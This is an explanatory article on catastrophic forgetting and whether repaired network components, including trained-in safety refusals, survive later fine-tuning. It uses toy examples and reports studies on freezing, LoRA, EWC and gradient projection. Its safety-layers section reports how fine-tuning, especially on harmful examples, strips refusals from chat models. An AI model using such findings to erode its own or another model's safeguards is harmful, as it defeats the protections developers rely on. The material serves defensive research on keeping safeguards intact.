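# Catastrophic forgetting and whether a repaired network component survives further training

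## What it means to repair part of a network and train the rest

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of behaviour that a neural network learned earlier, caused by training the network on new data. Psychologists who used small networks as models of human memory described it around 1990. Engineers now face it when they correct a fault in a trained network and someone later trains that network for another purpose. The correction might involve editing one stored fact, disabling a few neurons, or training in a safeguard. Testing it on the day of the repair can't show whether it will still work after the later training.

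A *repaired component* is the set of weights, neurons or layers that somebody changed to correct the network's behaviour. *Further training* means any weight updates made after the repair, for any purpose. It includes *fine-tuning*, which trains an already trained model on a smaller and narrower dataset.

### Weights, loss and updates

A network turns an input into an output by way of many adjustable numbers, its weights. Each artificial neuron multiplies the signals that reach it by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The resulting value, the neuron's activation, goes on to the next layer. To train the network, a program feeds it an example, compares the output with the wanted answer (the target) and boils the mismatch down to a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if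 that weight rose a little, and moves each weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Backpropagation is the usual method for computing those gradients, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The loss measures error only on the current data, so training updates the weights that an earlier skill depends on in the same way as any others.

### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

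Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the standard demonstration of catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network arithmetic in two lessons. They trained it on the seventeen sums that involve a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them all, then on the seventeen sums that involve a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the network's score on the ones sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials of the second lesson, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. In the early trials the network even got 2 + 1 and 1 + 2 wrong, although these sums were in both lessons.

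Some forgetting is normal. Barnes and Underwood found in 1959 that people who learn a list of word pairs gradually forget it as they learn a second list that gives the same first words new partners. When McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of that experiment on a network, it had lost nearly all of the first list by a stage at which people still recalled about half. They tried the obvious remedies, which were changing the number of neurons, changing the learning rate, adding practice on the first list, and freezing some of the connections, but none helped enough. Freezing was therefore first tried as a remedy in the same work that identified the problem.

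Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, also found this problem in networks that studied items one after another. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. As learning went on, their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones also declined or fluctuated erratically, whereas people's improves. He tried several variants, including one that began with earlier memories and one with an added context signal, but none solved either problem.

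Training on tasks one after another causes the forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen's network learned both word lists without difficulty when trained on them together. French describes a parallel in rats that press a lever for food after a fixed delay. Rats that learned a 40-second delay, then an 8-second one, took as long to relearn the 40-second delay as if they had never learned it. Rats that had learned both delays in the same period could switch between them quickly. French offers complete erasure as one reasonable explanation of the first result, but the evidence is only behavioural, since nobody examined the rats' synapses.

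McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff proposed that networks retain earlier learning so much worse than people do because one set of weights serves every answer, and French adopts this explanation. Sharing weights is useful because what a network learns about one input carries over to similar inputs, but it also means that learning the twos changes the weights that held the ones. French pictures all possible weight settings as a landscape. Learning the first task takes the network to a point that suits that task, and learning the second moves it to another point, which may be useless for the first even if it is close by.

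Most early remedies were meant to make different inputs use different neurons. They reduced forgetting, but the sparser codes generalised less well to new cases. McRae and Hetherington found that, in subjects with a lot of regularity, a network first trained on a random sample of the subject no longer forgot catastrophically when it learned further examples. The 1989 percentages come from small networks that began from random weights, so this result is a good reason not to apply them to large pretrained models.

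A learning system needs both plasticity, the ability to change when new information arrives, and stability, the ability to keep what it already holds. The two trade off against each other, so any method for protecting a repair gives up some plasticity to gain some stability.

### An example with two weights

A network with two weights can show the difficulty. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both weights start at 0.5. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, which the network already outputs, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0, but the network outputs 0.5.

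We now train on B alone, using half the squared error as the loss, so the gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by that weight's input. For w1 this is initially 0.5 × 1, so w1 falls. For w2 it is 0.5 × 0, so w2 doesn't change. With a learning rate of 0.5, w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and on towards 0 as the network learns B. The answer to A therefore falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.625 and on towards 0.5, half its original value.

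Freezing w1, which means excluding it from all updates, keeps A at exactly 1. But the answer to B is just w1, so B stays wrong permanently. Freezing only w2 doesn't protect A, because training on B never changes w2 anyway.

The network also has enough capacity for both tasks, since setting w1 = 0 and w2 = 1 answers both perfectly. Training on B alone never reaches this setting because no example of B pushes w2 up. If training continues to include examples of A, each decrease in w1 causes an error on A, and that error pushes w2 up until the weights settle at 0 and 1. The outcome therefore depends on which weights are allowed to change and which examples remain in training.

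### Kinds of repair

Researchers have formal standards for a successful network repair. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) requires that a score for how badly the network violates the desired property fall to a chosen threshold, and that accuracy on clean data drop by no more than a chosen tolerance. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, want a repair to fix the known bad inputs, fix similar ones, leave dissimilar ones alone and run efficiently. All these conditions apply to the network when the repair is finished, so a repair could meet every one of them and still be lost soon after training resumes.

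Repairs differ in which parts of the network they change, and that determines how further training can affect them. The least targeted kind trains the whole network further on examples of the fault paired with the right answers. A safeguard trained into a model is a repair of this kind. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that fine-tuning on a small set of inputs the network gets wrong raises the risk of what they call drawdown, where the network forgets some of its original training while learning to handle those inputs correctly.

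Repairing the whole model seems to fix faults better than repairing only some layers or neurons. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested sixteen repair methods of all three kinds under one experimental set-up. Whole-model methods corrected the most errors and raised accuracy the most. No method was best at fixing while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and compatibility with the old model, and all of them did worse as models grew. The success of whole-model methods is a problem for protecting a repair during later training, because a fix spread over all the weights leaves no separate repaired part to freeze while the rest trains.

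A knowledge edit is much narrower, changing selected weights to alter one stored fact. Researchers have directly tested whether such edits last through fine-tuning.

Another kind of repair removes neurons by holding their output at zero or some other constant. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with a guarantee. First, a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region, checks the network. Where the proof fails, the method splits the region in two and tries again on each half. Once it can split no further, it takes an input that violates the property, finds the neuron whose output contributes most to the violation, and shifts that output to a new constant until the proof succeeds. A gate then sends inputs from that region to the altered network and all other inputs to the original. Across 587 repair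 tasks on aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition, the method succeeded in roughly 95 to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, and the repaired networks were 97.5% faithful to the originals.

Other repairs change only one layer. An engineer can replace the layer with one built or trained elsewhere, assuming that it will keep doing the same job as long as its weights are fixed. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead look for the smallest change to an existing layer that fixes the fault. This is difficult in an ordinary network because a weight affects both which neurons switch on and what values they compute. In their small example, raising one weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope of the output for inputs between 1 and 2, but it also moves the start of that range from 1 to 0.5, which changes the output for inputs the repair wasn't meant to affect. Their solution gives the network two channels,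 one that determines which neurons switch on and one that computes the values. When the first channel is held fixed, the output changes linearly with the weights of any one layer in the second, so a standard optimisation method called linear programming can find the smallest repair.

*WARP* (2026) extends guaranteed repair to the inner layers of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It approximates how the weights affect the margin by which each answer outscores the alternatives. It then solves for a weight change that gives the repaired inputs a set margin and preserves the margin for inputs whose answers should stay the same, recomputes the approximation, and repeats. The guarantee for those other inputs holds only to the extent that the approximation is accurate, so *WARP* finishes by checking the real network.

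### What a provable patch proves

The last kind of repair leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new components beside them. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents one such method, REASSURE, for networks built from ReLU neurons, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear formula within each. If an input in one region gives a bad output, REASSURE adds a small patch network that corrects the formula in that region and whose effect drops to zero just outside it.

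Fu and Li give the example of a network with two inputs whose output must not exceed 2, but which outputs 2.6 at (0.9, 0.9). Throughout the faulty region, the network computes 3x1 + x2 − 1. The patch subtracts half of x1 and half of x2, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7. A support network outputs 1 inside the region and drops steeply to 0 beyond its border, which switches the correction off elsewhere. Fu and Li prove that a patch of this kind exists for any faulty input and that it doesn't alter outputs away from the repaired region. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also leaves the original network unmodified and trains separate patch modules, each for a particular pattern of faults.

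Further training can bring the fault back even though this repair is a small, separate patch that comes with a proof and can be frozen. The proof applies only to the sum of the patch and the original network as it was when repaired. Suppose further training raises the original network's output at (0.9, 0.9) from 2.6 to 3.5. The frozen patch still subtracts 0.9, so the total is 2.6, the same faulty output as before the repair.

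Work on verification assumes that a guarantee won't last indefinitely once the weights start to change. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) gives each weight an interval instead of a single value and proves the property for the whole range. The proof holds as long as training keeps the weights inside their intervals. Once they leave, the verifier has to start over from the current weights. Wider intervals allow more training but loosen the bounds, and beyond some width the proof fails. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) instead proves the property again on the updated network, using the earlier proof to save time.

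Fu and Li warn that when a network is repaired by retraining or by changing its weights directly, fixing a new bad input can undo the fix for an old one. Limiting the change to a few weights or one layer doesn't prevent this, since even one weight can affect outputs across the whole input space.

### Three ways to lose a repair

In this version of the two-weight example, w2 is a repair. The network began with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0, and it output 0.5 for A when the correct output was 1. Someone then raised w2 to 0.5, which corrected the output. The second input now reaches w2 through an earlier weight v, which equals 1. Further training can bring back the wrong output in three ways.

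In *overwriting*, a repair fails because its own weights change, as when new data pull w2 back to 0. In *input drift*, it fails because earlier parts of the network now send the repaired part different signals, as when v falls to 0 and the signal that w2 multiplies becomes 0. In *routing around*, or bypass, it fails because other weights come to produce the old behaviour while the repaired ones stay the same, as when training on task B drove w1 to 0.

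| State of the network | Repaired weight w2 | Signal reaching w2 | Answer to A | Answer to A with w2 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the repair | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overwriting | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input drift | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routing around | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three failures give the same wrong answer, 0.5, so a test of behaviour shows that the repair has failed but not how. The failures also need different remedies. Freezing w2 would have prevented the overwriting but not the other two failures.

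Comparing the part's weights before and after training detects overwriting. The comparison is exact and takes little compute, but it is easy to read too much into the result. Fu and Li say that changes in weights may be a poor proxy for changes in what the network computes, since a large change to a weight can be harmless and a small one very harmful. A stronger check is to copy the saved weights back into the trained network. In the toy case, this restores A after overwriting but does not fix the other two failures.

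Researchers can detect input drift by running the same inputs through a saved copy of the network and the further-trained version, then comparing the activations that enter and leave the repaired part. If the part's weights match but its incoming activations differ, the change came from earlier in the network. The choice of inputs matters because the part can receive familiar signals on ordinary data but unfamiliar ones on the cases the repair was meant to fix. Some drift is harmless because later layers have adjusted to it.

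Only testing behaviour can show whether any of these changes did damage. You et al. compare a model before and after its repair by measuring the share of inputs that the earlier model gets right and the later one gets wrong. The same formula can measure how much of a repair is lost in further training, with the repaired model as the earlier one, the further-trained model as the later one, and the cases the repair was meant to fix as the inputs. The result also depends on what counts as forgetting. According to French, the first studies counted a pattern as forgotten if any output strayed too far from the right value. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead timed how long the network took to relearn the old material, and often found it very quick. A failed answer is therefore weak evidence of erasure, although later work found cases where the loss went deeper.

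Routing around takes the most work to establish, because the repaired part's weights and incoming signals may both look unchanged. The tester has to remove the part, by setting its contribution to zero, and see whether the behaviour still depends on it. In the last row of the table, removing w2 takes the answer from 0.5 to 0, so the repair still adds its original 0.5 and the loss must lie elsewhere. In a larger network, where contributions don't simply add up, the old behaviour can appear after a bypass and stay the same when the repaired part is removed, because it runs through other weights.

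When a repair works by removing a connection, the fault can return without any change in the repaired part. Suppose the network wrongly answers 1 to the input (1, 1), with w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, and an engineer sets w1 to zero and freezes it. If training on new data rewards the old answer, w2 rises to 1 and the fault returns, even though w1 is still zero and its input hasn't changed.

The removal test is worth running even when the behaviour looks fine. If the network still gives the right answers without the repaired part, the rest of the network has learned to produce them, and the part itself may be doing nothing. That is a success if only the right answers matter, but anyone who froze the part to preserve them is now relying on weights that aren't frozen.

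## The case for freezing the repaired part

The surest way to stop further training from overwriting a repair is to freeze the repaired weights. Frozen weights stay the same whatever the dataset, learning rate or number of steps, whereas a penalty on weight changes only makes overwriting less likely. Freezing doesn't require knowing what the later data will contain or having the examples used for the repair, and anyone can confirm afterwards that the weights haven't changed by comparing them with a saved copy.

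Freezing also takes almost no computation. It doesn't address drift in the frozen part's inputs or the rest of the network routing around it, so it is enough only if those failures are rare in ordinary fine-tuning, which only experiments can determine.

### How a gradient mask works

A gradient mask holds a one or a zero for each weight and multiplies the gradient before the update:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

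A weight with a mask of 0 stays fixed, and a weight with a mask of 1 trains as usual. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) uses every weight to compute the output but treats the protected ones as constants when computing gradients. Backpropagation still passes through a frozen layer to the layers before it, so those layers keep learning and the frozen part's input can drift.

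With some training programs, a mask isn't enough. At every step, the AdamW optimiser, a common choice for language models, adjusts each weight using recent gradients and also removes a small fraction of the weight, which is called weight decay. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) gives a formula for AdamW in which the decay term doesn't involve the gradient, so a weight whose gradient is always zero still shrinks. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes one part in 100,000, and after 10,000 steps the frozen weight has lost nearly 10% of its value. A safe implementation leaves frozen weights out of the optimiser or copies the saved values back after every step.

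Freezing also requires choosing which weights to protect. Kim and colleagues rank them by how strongly each affects the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, then freeze the top share in each layer. They tested this on a safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. After fine-tuning it on another task, they scored how unsafe its answers were, averaged over four ways of asking for harmful content. The score was 53.84 with nothing frozen, 33.95 with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.44 with 30% and 18.43 with 50%. Going from 30% to 50% lowered the score by only three more points.

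Kim and colleagues think single weights are the wrong things to freeze, and the two-weight network from the previous section shows why. Task A needed w1 + w2 = 1, task B pulled w1 down, and freezing either weight alone left the network wrong on one of the tasks. If we instead freeze the sum w1 + w2 and let training change only the difference, every decrease in w1 comes with an equal increase in w2. The answer to A stays at exactly 1, and training on B alone moves the weights to w1 = 0 and w2 = 1, which solves both tasks.

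In a real network, Kim and colleagues find such combinations by recording the signals that reach each layer on the safety examples. They use the main directions of those signals as new coordinates for the weights. Freezing 10% of the values in these coordinates lowered the unsafe score to 14.67, a better result than freezing half of the ordinary weights. However, the method needs safety examples at the start. The individual weights also change, so one can no longer tell whether the protection held by simply comparing them with a saved copy.

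### Designs built on frozen weights

*Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) gives each task its own network, called a column. When a second task arrives, the method freezes the first column's weights and adds a second column with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives signals from the layer below it in its own column and, through trainable sideways connections, from the layer below it in the old one. Signals between columns run only from old to new.

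This gives the strongest guarantee of any design here. The first column's output stays exactly the same for every possible input, because its weights and everything that feeds into them are frozen. But the guarantee covers only that column's output. The new column can reuse, modify or ignore the old features, so a fault repaired in the first column can reappear in the second. The network also grows with each task, so ten tasks need ten columns and 45 linked pairs of columns.

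*PackNet* (2017) fits several tasks into one network of fixed size. After training on the first task, it prunes the network by setting the least important weights to zero, briefly retrains the remaining weights to recover lost accuracy, and then freezes them. The second task trains only the pruned weights, although it can also use the frozen ones. The same steps repeat for each later task, and a stored mask records which weights each task uses.

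Running the network with the first task's mask switches off all the weights trained later, so the output for that task is exactly what it was after pruning. Any other adjustable settings, such as those that rescale signals between layers, have to stay fixed too. Any loss on the first task comes from the pruning, before the freeze. *PackNet* describes this loss as minimal in tests on several types of image-recognition network. The guarantee fails if nobody knows which task an input belongs to, because without the right mask the later weights add to the same sums as the frozen ones. Free weights also run out. If every task keeps half of what is left, the fifth task gets about 3% of the network.

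Adapters are small trainable modules that engineers insert into a frozen network. In LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, the added parts are pairs of thin matrices. Beside a frozen weight matrix W, it trains matrices B and A, and the layer computes with

W + BA

A 768-by-768 matrix holds 589,824 weights. At rank 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so together they have 12,288 trainable weights, about 2% as many.

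LoRA leaves the stored weights W unchanged, so removing the adapter restores the repaired model exactly. While the adapter is active, though, the layer uses W + BA, and BA can cancel the repair. If a repaired weight is 0.5 and the adapter adds −0.5, the effective weight is 0, so the repair is overwritten in practice even though the stored weight is still 0.5. If the adapter is always on, the repair's survival therefore depends on what the adapter learns during training.

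To avoid the adapter's extra computation, a developer can merge its update BA into W and store only the sum. The repaired weights then can't be recovered unless somebody kept a copy of them, or kept A and B so that BA can be subtracted. Leaving adapters off the repaired layers keeps those layers' weights fixed, but adapters elsewhere can still change the inputs they receive.

### Freezing the layers behind refusals

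*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) provides the best direct evidence for this view. Li, Yao and colleagues searched safety-trained models for a part worth freezing, then tested whether freezing it protected the safeguard. They used four small chat models that were current at the time: Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat from Meta, gemma-2b-it from Google and Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct from Microsoft.

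They first compared how each model processes ordinary and malicious questions. They put every question into the same template, so the last piece of text was always identical and any difference in the model's internal signal there had to come from how the layers processed the question. For each layer, they measured the angle between the signals for two ordinary questions and the angle between the signals for an ordinary and a malicious one, averaging over 500 random pairs. In the early layers the two angles were nearly the same. In the middle layers a gap opened and widened, then levelled off. Three of the models had available versions from before safety training, and these showed no gap.

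That gave a rough range. To narrow it, they multiplied the weights in a candidate range of layers by a constant a little above 1 (or, for Phi-3, below 1) and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Strengthening a layer that matters for safety should raise the count, and adding an irrelevant layer should lower it. Llama-2-7b-chat refused 268 questions when they strengthened layers 7 to 14 and 297 when they added layer 6, but only 189 when they added layer 5 as well, so they set the lower boundary at layer 6. The same search in Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave layers 6 to 12, out of 32 layers numbered from 0.

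They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 harmless examples, with and without freezing those layers, and asked each model 520 malicious questions. The table gives the percentage that each model answered.

| Model and its safety layers | Before fine-tuning | Safety layers frozen | Nothing frozen | Only earlier layers frozen | Only later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–12 | 5.77 | 9.62 | 44.42 | 59.42 | 37.31 |
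| Llama-2-7b-chat, 6–14 | 1.35 | 2.88 | 10.58 | 33.65 | 13.65 |
| gemma-2b-it, 6–11 | 3.27 | 5.58 | 18.27 | 19.42 | 19.81 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, 11–15 | 0.77 | 7.12 | 40.00 | 34.04 | 35.12 |

Training on harmless data alone damaged the unprotected models a lot, and freezing the safety layers prevented most of that damage. GPT-4 also rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 1.21 with the safety layers frozen and 2.41 with nothing frozen.

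The last two columns matter most for the argument. Freezing layers 13 to 31 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct helped only slightly, even though that is nineteen layers and there are only seven safety layers. The protection therefore can't come merely from training fewer weights. Freezing only the earliest layers was worse than freezing nothing in three of the four models, perhaps because it pushed more of the change into the safety layers. Location within a layer range wasn't the only factor, though, since freezing the same proportion of individually chosen neurons barely helped.

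Freezing the safety layers also did little harm to performance on the new task. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched reference answers about equally well with and without the freeze, scoring 0.285 and 0.277 on word overlap. Its general-knowledge score was 0.654 with the freeze and 0.649 without. Llama-2-7b-chat did slightly worse on the new task with the freeze, scoring 0.248 compared with 0.270 without.

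The protection weakened when the new data contained harmful examples. When Li and colleagues added harmful examples equal to 5% of the ordinary ones, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 7.9% of the malicious questions with the freeze and 26.0% without it. At 20%, the figures were 68.3% and 93.5%. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) retested the idea on the same four models and six others. They found that refusals largely disappeared when the training data were harmful, although freezing still helped when only a few harmful examples were included by accident. The experiments therefore support freezing as protection against careless fine-tuning on models of up to 14 billion parameters, but not against new data that directly train the model in the behaviour that the repair removed.

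### Freezing nearly everything

Another option is to freeze almost the whole network, including the parts that nobody repaired. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) compared LoRA, which does this, with ordinary fine-tuning on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. The model learned four tasks in a row: judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases, judging grammar and recognising positive or negative reviews. Pandey measured forgetting as the drop in a task's accuracy between just after the model learned it and the end of training, averaged over the first three tasks. Over five runs, forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. For RoBERTa-base, a similar model, the figures were 24.2 and 1.7.

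Experiments with partial freezing suggest that freezing the weights accounts for most of the reduction in forgetting. Pandey found forgetting of 14.8 points with the first ten of BERT's twelve layers frozen, which left 13.5% of the weights trainable, and 13.2 points with eleven layers frozen. Also freezing the attention weights of the last layer brought the frozen share to about 95% and reduced forgetting to 5.2 points. With all twelve layers frozen and only the final classifier training, forgetting was 3.1 points, compared with 2.6 for LoRA on every layer in the same set of runs. Each comparison rests on three runs, and Pandey calls them exploratory.

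LoRA had much less to forget than ordinary fine-tuning because it had learned much less. Average accuracy just after learning each task, calculated by adding the forgetting back to the final accuracy, was about 79% with ordinary fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA. Guessing would score about 50%, because all four tasks are two-way choices. After all four tasks, ordinary fine-tuning still had the higher average accuracy, at 64.5% compared with 59.5% for LoRA, even though it forgot more. Both methods used the same small learning rate, which may have left LoRA undertrained, so the experiment probably overstates both how much LoRA protects against forgetting and how much it limits learning.

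When Pandey added two more tasks to the sequence, average forgetting under LoRA was still only 5.6 points, but the paraphrase task lost about 36. Although the frozen base stayed intact, the paraphrase skill was in the trainable weights, which kept changing with each new task. A repair stored in an adapter is vulnerable in the same way if someone keeps training that adapter.

### What freezing costs in new learning

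*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) says that methods which freeze safety-critical weights inherently limit how far a model can adapt. The extent of this limit depends on which weights they freeze. Han and colleagues measured this on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters by freezing one group of weights at a time during training. When they fine-tuned three of the models on Korean instructions, freezing the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of each layer's capacity, reduced forgetting by 8.2% to 47.8% and new learning by 16.3% to 26.3%. Freezing the attention weights reduced forgetting by 15.5% to 42.7% and new learning by less than 1%.

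They found an even better trade-off when they trained five models on plain Korean text. A model's output embeddings are the weights that turn its final internal signal into a score for each possible next word or word fragment. Freezing the output embeddings that typically had the smallest gradients removed 31.3% to 51.0% of the forgetting without reducing new learning. Most of these weights belong to fragments that rarely appear in the Korean text. Each training step pushes the scores of absent fragments down slightly, and the optimiser scales these tiny pushes up into full-sized updates. These updates don't help the model learn, so preventing them does no harm. Editing the same weights after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, which is a good reason to protect them during training.

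Freezing can even help the new learning. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) freezes selected weights while a model trains on worked examples, to protect skills it gained earlier through reinforcement learning (training by reward). The paper argues that this also reduces overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its examples. Using less data or a lower learning rate would also reduce forgetting, but the model might then learn less from the new examples.

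*Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) studies a linear model with some weights shared between tasks and others specific to each task. It proves that freezing the shared weights causes less forgetting than training everything, under conditions that hold when successive tasks need similar weights. If the total number of weights is fixed, having too few trainable ones means the model learns the new task badly, while having too many leaves less room for shared knowledge. Real networks aren't linear, but the result fits the safety-layers experiment, where the new data were ordinary conversations of the kind the models already handled and freezing did little harm.

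Weights that can't move may also make later training harder. *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning* (Zilly, Achille and colleagues, 2021) describes weights that get stuck without anyone freezing them. Suppose part of a network computes a × b × c × input, and all three weights are zero. The gradient for a is proportional to b × c, which is zero, and the same holds for b and c, so none of them can leave zero. Weight decay tends to drive groups of weights into this state. Image classifiers that started with 98% of their weights at zero reached 92.1% accuracy when each zero weight had a nonzero partner, but only 14.0% when the zeros came in linked groups of three.

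The effect was much smaller in pretrained networks, where freeing the stuck weights before retraining raised accuracy on the new task by 0 to 1.5 points across ten changes of task. Stuck weights are only an analogy for deliberately frozen ones, because a repaired part with nonzero weights still passes signals and gradients to its neighbours. The comparison applies more directly to repairs that switch neurons off. If an engineer zeroes a neuron's constant offset and every weight into and out of it, none of them receives a gradient, so the neuron stays off without a mask and new tasks can't use it.

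## The case for slowing change instead of forbidding it

An alternative to freezing is to let every weight train but penalise some changes more than others, or rule out only certain combinations of changes. Machine-learning researchers call these penalties and constraints *regularisation*. Regularisation should limit new learning less than freezing does, and it can also protect weights outside the repaired part.

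The argument for slowing change relies on spare capacity. A large network can do a task equally well with many different weight settings, so one that does the new task probably lies close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues based elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on this idea in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They compare it to attaching each weight to its old value with a spring that is stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task.

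### Deriving the penalty

One can think of training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Suppose the data consist of an old task A and a new task B, and write θ for the weights. If the two sets of data are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. Everything the network learned from task A is therefore in the middle term, which is the probability of each weight setting given A's data.

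That probability is too complicated to compute exactly for a neural network. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on θ*, the weights at the end of training on A, and treats each weight as independent of the others. The log of a Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre, multiplied by a number that is larger for narrower curves. Calling that number F_i for weight i and reversing the signs gives the loss that EWC minimises:

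loss = new-task loss + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

The setting λ controls how much the old task counts relative to the new one. F_i measures how strongly the old task depends on weight i. EWC computes it as the squared gradient of the log-probability of the network's answers, averaged over the old task's data. Near a minimum of the old task's loss, F_i equals the loss's curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weight moves away.

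Consider one weight with an old value of 1, a new-task loss of ½θ² and λ = 1. The new task alone would take the weight to 0. With the penalty, the total loss is ½θ² + ½F(θ − 1)², whose slope is zero at

θ = F / (1 + F)

If F = 4, the weight settles at 0.8. If F = 0.1, it settles at about 0.09, almost where the new task alone would have taken it. Freezing the weight corresponds to an infinite F, and ordinary training corresponds to F = 0.

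### What EWC protects in a repaired network

EWC can slow all three failures described earlier. In the repaired two-weight network, w1 and w2 were both 0.5 and the earlier weight v was 1. With half the squared error as the loss, F for each weight is the square of how fast the answer changes with that weight. For task A, F is 1 for both w1 and w2, and 0.25 for v. EWC therefore resists overwriting of w2, drift caused by v and a bypass through w1, whereas freezing w2 stops only the overwriting.

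This protection depends on the examples used to measure F. Suppose a weight has an F of 4 on the inputs that a repair fixed and 0 on all others. If those inputs make up one in a thousand of the old examples, the average F is only 0.004, and the weight in the calculation above ends at 0.004 instead of 0.8. The repair is then lost even though EWC worked as designed. It is safer to measure F separately on the repaired cases and give them their own penalty. The developer can then pass on the F values and the old weights without the examples.

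Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task properly. With EWC, it learned new tasks and still did well on the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the comparison with shuffled and rotated digits. They also found much less forgetting with EWC than with ordinary training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

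A harder test used sets of ten Atari games, which each agent played in turn, returning to each several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues capped each game's score at 1, roughly human level, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned several games but didn't match ten separate networks trained on one game each. The EWC agents also kept recent experience from each game and had a few game-specific settings, so EWC wasn't their only protection against forgetting.

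To find out why the agents fell short, the team trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that mostly affected weights with a low F did less damage than noise spread evenly, so F is a useful guide to which weights matter. But noise limited to changes that should have had no effect, according to F, did just as much damage as the low-F noise. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights. This is a serious weakness for protecting a repair, because EWC leaves those weights almost free to move.

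### Measuring importance during training

EWC measures a weight's importance once, after the old task is finished, whereas Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measure it throughout training. At each step, their method multiplies the weight's gradient by the change in the weight, which gives the weight's approximate contribution to the fall in the loss. At the end of the task, it divides the sum of these contributions by the square of the distance the weight moved, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The result sets the strength of a penalty like EWC's.

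For example, if a weight moved from 0 to 1 and accounted for a fall of 2 in the loss, its importance is about 2 / 1² = 2. The penalty is then 2(θ − 1)², the same as EWC's with F = 4 and λ = 1. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) explains that, under plain gradient descent, each weight's contribution can be estimated by adding up its own squared updates, although this requires storing more than the weight's current value.

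Synaptic intelligence suits repairs that someone trained into a network while keeping these running totals, but not repairs that an engineer calculated and wrote directly into the weights, which have no training path to measure. EWC can still compute F for those repairs, since it needs only the finished network and some examples.

### Removing the directions that disturb old answers

EWC and synaptic intelligence both score weights one at a time, so they miss cases where changes to two weights cancel out. In the original two-weight example, task A requires w1 + w2 = 1, task B requires w1 = 0, and both weights start at 0.5. EWC with λ = 1 gives both weights an F of 1. Training on B pulls w1 toward 0 while the penalty pulls it back toward 0.5, so it settles at 0.25. Nothing pushes w2 up to compensate, so the output for A is 0.75 instead of 1, and the output for B is 0.25 instead of 0. A larger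 λ improves A but worsens B.

Gradient projection avoids this compromise by restricting the direction of each update. The output for A stays the same if the update has no component along A's input, (1, 1). At the start, the gradient for B is (0.5, 0). Removing its component along (1, 1) leaves (0.25, −0.25), so training lowers w1 and raises w2 by the same amount. This solves both tasks, as freezing the sum w1 + w2 did in the previous section.

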